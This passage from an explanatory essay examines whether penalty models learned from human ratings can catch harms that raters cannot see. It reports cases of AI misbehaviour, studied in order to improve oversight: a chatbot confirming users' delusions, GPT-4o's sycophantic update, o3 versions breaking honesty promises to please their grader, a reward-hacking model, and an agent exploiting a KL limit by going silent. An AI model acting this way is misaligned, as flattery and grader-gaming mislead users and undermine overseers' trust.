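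The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was part of the design, since human evaluators often lack the full context too. Chandna and colleagues reply that this is not in the paper, and that the judges in the earlier study that inspired the set-up had other information to check the arguments against.

The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward, and did not repeat the human study. The repaired model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those answers were. On the programming task, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they did not rerun that experiment with the faults repaired.

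The original claim survives in a narrower form. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critique gives no reason to doubt those measurements. They show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate if its reward comes from something that cannot check the truth. But they no longer reliably indicate how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally make sure that the models can see the material in question. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say it has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

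The repaired experiment also suggests when training on ratings is safe enough. If the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it, telling the truth may be the easiest way to earn approval. This doesn't hold for harms that raters can't see, because they give no credit for avoiding them. For those harms, the faulty set-up may be the better comparison, even though it poorly imitated how companies train chatbots.

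### Harm to the rater's own judgement

Chatbot companies often ask users to rate the conversations they have just had, so the person judging a conversation may also be the person it harmed. If a chatbot persuades a user of a false claim, the user may rate the conversation highly because they now believe the claim.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might weaken users' control over their own lives by leaving them with false beliefs, leading them to adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or getting them to act against their values. In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that the intelligence services were following them, called their partners "toxic", or wrote dozens of romantic messages for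 them to send word for word.

Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential for each appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

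These figures measure the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do. They also rely on AI judgement, as one Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. The second model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose test because the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

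To find out whether users liked these conversations, the researchers applied the same method to a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three types of distortion and consistently across subjects. People choose whether to leave feedback, so the sample may not be typical. It also doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. But the potential for harm clearly did not show up as lower approval from these users.

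When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Conversations in which users had apparently acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts got fewer thumbs-up than average. Some of these users wrote that they immediately regretted sending a message, or that it "wasn't me". But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average. People can rate a conversation lower if they come to see the harm and regret it, but a false belief can prevent them from seeing it.

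Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering answers among those picked changed little as the samples grew. It would have risen if the model had favoured such answers and fallen if it had learned to avoid them. The model favoured these answers less than users' raw feedback might suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

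Some of the answers that this test classed as disempowering look harmless. In one conversation, an overwhelmed user who has not eaten by one in the afternoon asks the AI to "just decide" what to do next. The preference model gave 0.838 to the answer classed as disempowering, which told the user to eat at once and then work for 45 minutes, and −0.139 to an answer that also recommended eating but left the decision to the user. Many people would reasonably prefer the direct answer, and it is hard to say what harm it does. The AI that classified the answers was also inconsistent, sometimes putting answers that did not seem to differ into different classes. The result is therefore weak evidence that preference models reward harm, although it shows that this one was not trained to notice loss of autonomy.

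The same problem appeared on a larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

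OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update before launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' response, a decision it now calls wrong. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement on the episode, blames too much focus on "short-term feedback".

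OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment by the company responsible, and OpenAI could not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings because it released several changes together. Its account of the launch decision is stronger evidence, because the company describes launching on the basis of users' favourable ratings despite experts' unfavourable impressions, and regretting it.

In both cases, people other than the users could recognise the problem. Researchers reading Sharma and colleagues' examples can see that Claude should not confirm a delusion, and OpenAI reversed its update within days. A penalty model trained on outside reviewers' judgements might therefore catch much of what a model trained on users' judgements would miss. The reviewers would still have to remain free of the AI's influence, which may become difficult if they rely on similar systems for information and advice.

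### Harms that nobody has thought of

Sometimes there is no better-informed reviewer to ask. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans, are a well-documented case. In the 1920s, most refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride. These could poison people when they leaked, and some could also burn. In 1928, the American engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues identified a CFC that was neither flammable nor noticeably toxic. Midgley demonstrated this to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

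By the standards of the time, this was a large improvement in safety. A careful reviewer in 1930 would have asked whether CFCs burned, exploded or poisoned people, and would have correctly concluded that they did not. A penalty model trained on such reviewers' ratings would probably have scored CFCs as less harmful than the gases they replaced. But the chemical stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them last long enough in the air to reach the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the atmosphere's ozone.

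The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger in 1974, 44 years after Midgley's demonstration. They calculated that ultraviolet light in the stratosphere would break CFCs apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions regenerate it. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported severe seasonal ozone losses over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFC production.

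More information about the gas would not have been enough. In 1973, the year before Molina and Rowland's paper, James Lovelock and colleagues published measurements showing that a CFC had spread through the air over the Atlantic in both hemispheres. They considered it a useful tracer of air movements and wrote that it posed no conceivable hazard. Delayed harms are a related problem, but here people who already had evidence that the gas was accumulating did not recognise its connection with ozone.

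Molina and Rowland found the missing idea by asking where the gas went and combining the answer with what chemists already knew about light and chlorine, a decade before anyone reported the damage over Antarctica. People accepted that CFCs were harmful once they understood the mechanism, so the error was one of knowledge rather than values. But in 1930 no specialist understood the harm, so developers could not have given an expert's rating more weight, as they could with the groundwater chemist in the solvent example. That same year, Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how the natural ozone layer forms.

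One case cannot show how common such harms are. Collecting more cases would only partly help, because historians cannot count the harms that nobody has discovered yet.

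## Can a more cautious penalty catch the harms people miss?

Developers who suspect that a penalty model misses harms can make it more cautious. They can block plans at a lower penalty score, give the penalty more weight, or act on the harshest of several predictions. All three methods still rely only on predictions of how people would rate a plan. Developers can also use other information, by having the AI stay close to what a trusted person would do, refuse plans that people cannot understand, or avoid making large changes to the world. These precautions can stop some harms that nobody recognises, but they also rule out useful work.

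### Blocking at a lower score

A low threshold, like the one Saunders and colleagues first tried for their Atari Blocker, is a reasonable precaution when the overseer can see every catastrophe. Blocking harms the overseer cannot see means accepting far more false alarms.

Let q be the share of harmful plans whose harm is invisible, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. By definition, a threshold that blocks a share f of harmless plans also blocks a share f of the invisible harms. At best, it blocks all the visible harms, which make up 1 − q of the total. The catch rate therefore satisfies

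c ≤ (1 − q) + q·f

Solving for f gives the lowest possible false alarm rate:

f ≥ (c − (1 − q)) / q

| Share of harms that are invisible | False alarms needed to catch 90% | To catch 95% | To catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 83% | 97% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Developers can avoid false alarms only if they do not try to catch more harms than raters can recognise. Even if raters cannot recognise just one harm in twenty, catching 99% of all harms means blocking at least four out of five harmless plans.

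In the earlier example with 10,000 plans, 300 of the 1,000 harmful ones were invisibly harmful. To catch 95% of all harms, the penalty would have to stop 250 of those 300, which would also block 7,500 of the 9,000 harmless plans. Of the 1,550 plans that still passed, 50 would be harmful, or 3.2%. A threshold that stopped only the visible harms would pass 9,300 plans, of which 300 would be harmful, also 3.2%. Once the visible harms are gone, a stricter threshold reduces harm only by reducing the number of plans the AI carries out, so rejecting the remaining plans at random would work equally well.

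Some developers could tolerate an 83% false alarm rate. If an AI proposes a hundred plans and needs only one, it still has plenty to choose from. But the plan it carries out is no less likely to have a harm that people cannot recognise.

### Giving the penalty more weight

Suppose an AI can choose between three plans and maximises R − λ·p, the reward minus the weighted penalty:

| Plan | Reward R | Penalty p | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 100 |
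|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly harmful | 12 | 0.95 | 11.05 | 7.25 | −83 |
| Invisibly harmful | 10 | 0.05 | 9.95 | 9.75 | 5 |
| Safe | 8 | 0.05 | 7.95 | 7.75 | 3 |

The AI chooses the visibly harmful plan when 12 − 0.95λ is greater than 10 − 0.05λ, which is true for any λ below about 2.2. Above that, it chooses the invisibly harmful plan. No value of λ makes it choose the safe plan, as with the solvent and the contractor in the factory example.

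Raising λ far enough can stop the AI from acting at all, but it rules out the safe plan before the invisibly harmful one. If doing nothing has zero reward and zero penalty, the safe plan becomes worse than doing nothing at λ = 160, while the invisibly harmful plan remains better until λ = 200.

A moderate increase in λ may even make things worse. At λ = 1, people would notice the damage and could stop the AI. At λ = 5, the AI would do something that hardly anyone objects to, and developers who judge the penalty by the number of complaints would conclude that it had worked.

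### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result about objectives that omit something people value. They describe the world as a list of attributes. People want more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The AI pursues an objective that depends on only some of these attributes.

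One of their examples is a system that recommends content on a website. It affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four, and limits on attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares at 100 or less. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

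Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Its first changes are improvements, raising the total to 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which lowers the total to 14.1.

Under the theorem's conditions, fully optimising any such incomplete objective pushes the true value below any given level. This holds for every continuous objective that increases with each attribute it includes, so changing the weights does not help, just as changing λ did not help in the example with three plans. If people value clean groundwater but their ratings do not depend on it, a penalty learned from those ratings leaves the objective incomplete in this way.

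One condition is that any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each further gain in revenue matters less while each further loss of well-being matters more. The other condition is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The damage a factory can do to one aquifer is limited, so the theorem does not predict unlimited loss there, although the loss may still be serious. Real systems also stop short of full optimisation, and in the recommendation example total value peaked partway through.

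An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 paper on rewards that treat steps towards a goal as goals themselves, gives an example of an almost correct reward, which is large for the real goal and small for an intermediate step. The agent can stay at the intermediate step indefinitely, but after reaching the goal it must spend a long time in a less rewarding state. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore never goes on to the goal. Reviewers might cause a similar problem by giving some credit for precautions that usually accompany safety, such as a long risk assessment.

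Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer a remedy, in which a person regularly revises the objective as the world changes. At each revision, the person looks at the current state and tells the AI to pursue the attributes that now matter most relative to the resources needed to increase them. In the recommendation example, they would switch from revenue to well-being once well-being had become scarce. The proof that this leads to steady improvement requires the AI to sacrifice one attribute only to gain another. If it could destroy value for almost nothing in return, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off immediately. The proof also requires the AI to change the world only slightly between revisions.

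The person in this proof can see every attribute and knows how much each one matters, so interaction can correct an objective that leaves something out because it was too complicated to write down. But interaction does not help with the solvent as long as nobody tests the groundwater.

### Models that learn to satisfy their grader

The example with three plans assumes that the AI cares only about its score. An AI could instead learn from its training what the developers were trying to achieve. If it knew about the groundwater, it might choose the safe plan even though the penalty gave it no reason to.

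In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models follow their grader, the automated process that scores their work, rather than their developers. They studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who preferred honesty, and for others they described the reverse. Each copy then attempted coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty.

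A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On average across 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied. The models' preferences changed comparatively little when the documents instead set users against developers and did not mention the grader.

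These were unfinished versions, so we cannot infer from these percentages how the released o3 behaves. But the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, so a penalty may control such a model quite well when graders recognise the harm. If a grader misses the harm in a plan and rates it as highly as a safe one, and the harmful plan earns more, a model that follows the grader has no reason to choose the safe plan, even if it knows about the harm.

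Training on a flawed grader may also strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. Changing the models' beliefs about the grader shifted their behaviour towards what the grader favoured, by an average of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

### Using the harshest of several predictions

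Developers can train several penalty models and act on whichever predicts the most harm. Suppose that model i outputs E[J | x] + εᵢ(x), where E[J | x] is the average rating that people would give plan x and εᵢ(x) is the model's own prediction error. The difference between two models' outputs is then

εᵢ(x) − εⱼ(x)

The average rating cancels out, along with any mistake that the raters share. Disagreement between the models can reveal prediction errors, but it gives no information about the judgement gap. If every model predicted the raters perfectly, the models would agree about every plan, including those whose harms the raters cannot recognise.

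Coste, Anwar and colleagues found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that using several reward models helps with the prediction gap. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the researchers used the reward models to pick the best. With a single reward model, choosing from more answers eventually made the chosen answer worse. This did not happen when each answer received the lowest of its five scores, even when the researchers had randomly mislabelled 25% of the training data. In reinforcement learning, the method also needed a small penalty for departing from the original language model.

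Using the lowest score is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. That was plausible in this experiment because a larger reward model both produced the labels and served as the standard of truth. Apart from the deliberate random errors, the labels were correct by definition, so the experiment had no judgement gap.

With real human ratings, the results were less encouraging. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that groups of five reward models outperformed single ones, especially if the five were pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text). On one summarisation task, a larger reward model, standing in for people, preferred the summaries chosen by such a group to the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for single reward models. Taking the lowest of the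 five scores generally worked less well than combining them in other ways.

All five reward models failed to penalise some faults. When the researchers trained a chatbot to be helpful, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models had learned similar associations from the same data and extended those associations in the same way to outputs unlike any in that data. Many raters would probably have objected to the results, so these were mostly prediction errors. Agreement between models can therefore be misleading even when the raters are right.

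Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge scores plans involving new chemicals 0.3 points too low for harm. The scores would be the same if those plans were 0.3 points less harmful and the judges were right. Only information from outside the group, such as a laboratory test, can show which is the case.

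Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. A more thorough search also exploits the remaining error further. Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on how much the average score of a group can overrate the best-scoring of K candidates. It grows with √(log K), so increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 raises the limit by about 41%.

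Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports signs of the same pattern between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, although its sample was small.

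*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The shared errors are a warning, but a rule that acts on the harshest prediction can use a single model's dissenting prediction, which a majority vote would ignore.

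Relying on the harshest of several models raises false alarms too. If 15 models each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless plans, independently of one another, taking the harshest verdict on each plan would flag 54% of harmless plans. The models in the legal test also answered from their own knowledge, whereas penalty models that all learn to predict the same raters are much less likely to differ.

### Staying close to what a trusted person would do

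Instead of asking people to recognise harmful plans, developers can try to keep an AI from behaving in ways that a trusted person never would. They can measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent that takes action a with probability π(a), and a reference that takes it with probability β(a), the divergence is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/β(a))

If the reference is the trusted person, β(a) is zero for any action that person would never take. Any chance of the agent taking such an action makes the divergence infinite, so a limit on the divergence would forbid the action completely, even if nobody could explain what was wrong with it. Companies already use this divergence to keep language models close to an earlier version during reinforcement learning, but that version only predicts human text.

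Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain why this difference matters in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but a model that predicts the person's behaviour well gives it a 1 in 200 chance. An agent that took the action once in 200 times would have zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person. An agent that always took it would have a divergence of only about 5.3 from the model, which a loose limit would permit.

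A careful predictor must give such actions some probability in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal predictor that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the person's behaviour and favours shorter ones. One program might describe how the person has acted so far. A slightly longer one might add that after a certain event, the person will do whatever maximises the agent's reward. If the event has never happened, both programs fit the evidence equally well, and the longer one is less probable only because of its extra length.

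An agent can therefore wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then maximise its reward. The resulting divergence depends mainly on how much code it takes to describe the event and the reward. It does not depend on how careful the person was or, directly, on the amount of training data. More data does make the simplest unprecedented event harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows extraordinarily slowly.

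They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. An agent played a teacher, and its reward depended on how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. Mixtral wrote those replies and also served as the reference from which the teacher's divergence was measured. A blank reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a total divergence limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student's replies were blank too. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral gave further silence a high probability. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the original model's teaching better than the trained agent's 88.7% of the time.

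The experiment shows an agent using a reference model's uncertainty to behave in a way that few teachers would. But silence in a classroom is not a catastrophe, and no real system can run the ideal predictor. Cohen and colleagues also did not test whether dangerous strategies would be as simple to describe as silence.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the rule to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The AI would keep every reasonably probable model of the person and give each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigned. If three models gave an action probabilities of 40%, 30% and zero, the AI would treat its probability as zero. If this left no acceptable action, the AI would ask for help. As long as the AI keeps an accurate model of the person, this limit is at least as strict as one based on the real person. The AI should need help less and less often, but nobody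 has found a practical way to compute the rule. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule could prevent an AI from fully using abilities that exceed people's.

Even perfect imitation would not remove the judgement gap. It could prevent harms from plans no person would choose, which a predicted rating cannot do. But a conscientious engineer might well choose the new solvent, and Midgley did choose CFCs. Cohen and colleagues assume that the trusted person avoids the outcomes developers want to prevent. People cannot reliably do this for harms they do not know they are causing.

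### Refusing plans that people cannot follow

People often know that they do not understand a plan, even if they cannot say whether it is harmful. Developers could ask raters whether a plan is harmful and whether they understand it, then block any plan that raters would call harmful or say they could not follow. This avoids the false alarm bound, because two plans with the same harm rating may differ in how well people understand them.

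Suppose that in the example with 10,000 plans, raters could not follow 60% of the plans with invisible harms and 30% of the harmless plans. Blocking these would stop 180 of the 300 invisible harms and 2,700 of the 9,000 harmless plans. If the penalty also caught all the visible harms, 6,420 plans would pass, of which 120, or 1.9%, would be harmful. This is lower than the 3.2% that remained at any threshold for harm alone. Lowering that threshold enough to stop as many invisible harms would have blocked 60% of the harmless plans.

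The rule could also have stopped many of the tangled, incorrect programs that evaluators accepted in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Training would then favour clearer code, which might make the remaining errors easier to find.

The main drawback is that people may want an AI precisely because it can do things they do not understand. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), a post about AIs that choose actions by predicted human approval, gives a made-up example. An AI trying to invent new nanotechnology must decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A simulated human cannot evaluate the idea because the real supervisor does not know what the words mean. Blocking the exploration might prevent either a disaster or a useful invention.

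Work already proven useful could fail such a test too. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Raters could accept evidence from trials instead of an explanation, but then a plan could pass even though nobody knew why it worked or what else it did.

A commenter on the post suggests rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated human can understand. The AI must have built its new concept from other ideas, some of which may be familiar to people. Such a reward could recover some of the lost work, but it would also reward explanations that only seem clear. The remaining errors could then be concentrated in plans that people wrongly believe they understand, much as Bowkis and colleagues expect in AI-written research.

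Many of the harms people miss come from plans they think they understand. Reviewers would probably say they understood the proposal to replace one solvent with another, since they know what a solvent does and how the factory uses it. An expert in 1930 would probably have said the same about CFCs. A penalty on plans that people don't understand would therefore be unlikely to block either one.

### Penalising large changes to the world

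An impact penalty counts how much an AI changes the world, whether or not anyone considers the change harmful. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

r − β·d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the actual state s is from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The weight must be large enough that an agent crossing a room takes a short detour around a vase, but small enough that an agent making an omelette still breaks the eggs.

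The choice of baseline affects what the agent does. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may prevent changes that it isn't causing. In one small simulated world, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent may undo its own work. In another simulated world, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

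Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. A vase that the agent puts on a conveyor belt may break only later, so they also project both cases into the future and compare the results.

They measure the size of a change by the options it removes. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, with 1 meaning that it certainly can and 0 that it cannot. The "relative reachability" penalty is the average loss over all N possible states y:

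d(s; s′) = (1/N)·Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose a room contains three vases that the agent can break but not repair. Each vase can be whole or broken, so the room has eight possible states, all reachable at first. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable states and gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all three leaves one and gives a penalty of 0.875. A simpler rule based only on whether the agent could restore the room would give the same penalty in both cases.

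Another measure, "attainable utility", considers a range of possible goals and calculates how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each one:

d(s; s′) = (1/M)·Σ |V(s′) − V(s)|

Here V is the most reward the agent could get from a state under one of the M goals. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it also penalises actions that make the agent more capable, such as acquiring resources it does not need for the task.

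With the right baseline, both measures avoided the unwanted behaviours in the simulations. Krakovna and colleagues do not claim a complete solution, and their simulated worlds consist of a few squares and objects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell provide theoretical support for the approach. They show that if an AI keeps constant every attribute its objective omits, improving that objective also improves the world by people's own standards. They add that it is hard to keep an AI from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

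An impact penalty could catch the solvent even though no reviewer knew about the breakdown product. If the AI predicted that the compound would collect in groundwater and be very hard to remove, the penalty would count clean water as a lost option. It might also have penalised CFCs before anyone suspected a danger to ozone, since releasing a gas that stays in the atmosphere for decades is hard to reverse.

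To count either change, the AI would need a sufficiently accurate model of the world and a description of the world that included such changes. A simulation can list every state, but developers have to choose which features of the real world to measure and how much weight to give each one. Lovelock and colleagues saw no hazard in the CFC they measured. If they had chosen the features, they might have left out trace gases or given them almost no weight.

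Much useful work also involves large changes that are hard to reverse. Building a dam or eradicating a disease removes many possible future states, and the penalty is the same whether people would miss those states or be glad to lose them. If developers lower β to allow such projects, or if the task reward is very high, the reward can also outweigh the penalty for harmful side effects. The AI incurs no penalty for doing nothing, even when people would come to harm without its help. A strict impact penalty in 1930 might have prevented the use of CFCs in home refrigerators, but it would also have left people with refrigerators that could poison them.

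Other harms involve little measurable change. A few characters can open a security hole in a program, and one conversation can leave a user with a false belief. A penalty based on physical changes will count both as small. If the penalty also covered changes in people's beliefs, it would penalise teaching someone something true, unless the AI could tell which beliefs were false.

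## Must a model trained on ratings copy the raters' ignorance?

A penalty model could learn from ratings what people mean by harm, then apply that idea with more knowledge than the raters have. A model trained on enough chemistry might flag a plan to use a harmful new solvent, even though reviewers approved every similar plan in its training data. Whether this happens depends on what kind of mistakes raters make and how closely the model fits those mistakes.

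Combining many ratings can correct most random mistakes, but not mistakes that the raters share. Suppose 101 raters judge a plan independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the raters instead share a blind spot, so that they all judge the same 60% of plans correctly and the other 40% incorrectly, the majority will always be wrong about that 40%, however many raters there are.

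### Learning from mostly wrong labels

A neural network can average out random mistakes across its training examples. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. It still recognised 91% of test images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of images of ten kinds of object, accuracy was about 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

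The networks succeeded because the errors were spread evenly across the labels. With 20 random labels for every correct one, an image of a 3 has the label "3" about 14% of the time and each of the other nine labels about 9.5% of the time. A network that learns the most common label therefore learns the right one. It needs more data as the noise increases. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the networks needed about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each, and 10,000 with 50.

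Rolnick and colleagues also made the errors less random by favouring particular wrong digits. With 20 noisy labels for every correct one, accuracy hardly changed until the favoured wrong digit was almost as common as the right one.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove a related result for K possible labels when all wrong labels are equally likely. With enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below

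(K − 1) / K

When the share of wrong labels is below this threshold, the correct label is still the most common one. The threshold is 90% for ten digits and 50% for a choice between "harmful" and "harmless". In the earlier example with 10,000 plans, 95% of the labels on invisibly harmful plans were wrong, far above the 50% threshold.

The noise in the image experiments also depended only on which digit an image showed, whereas raters' mistakes depend on the individual plan. Raters object to solvent in a river but not to a breakdown product in groundwater, and a network can learn to make the same distinction.

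### Are raters' mistakes predictable?

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a model trained on human ratings would learn the raters' mistakes. He calls these errors "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best explanation of people's ratings would include them. A model that had learned this explanation would correctly predict high ratings for whatever triggers the errors. Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly maximising a reward learned from those ratings would kill the raters. That conclusion requires an extremely capable AI, but the claim about prediction does not.

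One participant in an online forum discussion asked how this fits with the label-noise results. If networks do well even when most of their labels are wrong, biased ratings might reduce performance only slightly. A defender of Yudkowsky's view replied that the correct label in those experiments was always at least as common as any wrong one. By the defender's reading of the graphs, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when the favoured wrong digit became as common as the correct one. Yudkowsky is worried about mistakes that most raters make.

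A critic answered that frequently labelling one digit as another is also a simple, regular error, yet it did little damage. The defender thought the scoring had hidden the damage. If 20% of the 1s in the training data are labelled "7", a network may learn to give "7" a probability of 20% when shown a 1, but it still scores full marks because "1" is its most probable answer. The critic pointed out that accuracy on a harder set of images fell faster than this would predict, perhaps because noisy labels also make training less efficient.

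The point about scoring matters for a penalty that uses the predicted probability itself, because a mistake that only a fifth of raters make will still change that probability. The defender was also right about the main limitation of the label-noise experiments, which never included a mistake that most of the labels shared.

### Strong models with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied more realistic mistakes at OpenAI by using a small language model as the teacher. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, and its accuracy served as the ceiling. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

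(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that only matches its teacher recovers none of it.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers, but could recover more than 40% from teachers closer to their own ability.

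The results were worst for reward modelling, the task most like training a penalty model. Students had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Further training on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised that by 10 to 20 percentage points. Because the "correct" answers were themselves human ratings, even a perfect score would have shown only that a student could recover human judgement from a small model's poor imitation of it.

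Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits its teacher's labels should copy the teacher perfectly and do no better. This agrees with the earlier argument that the best prediction of a rating is the average rating. The students in the experiments outperformed their teachers because their training was limited. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it learned the teacher's mistakes.

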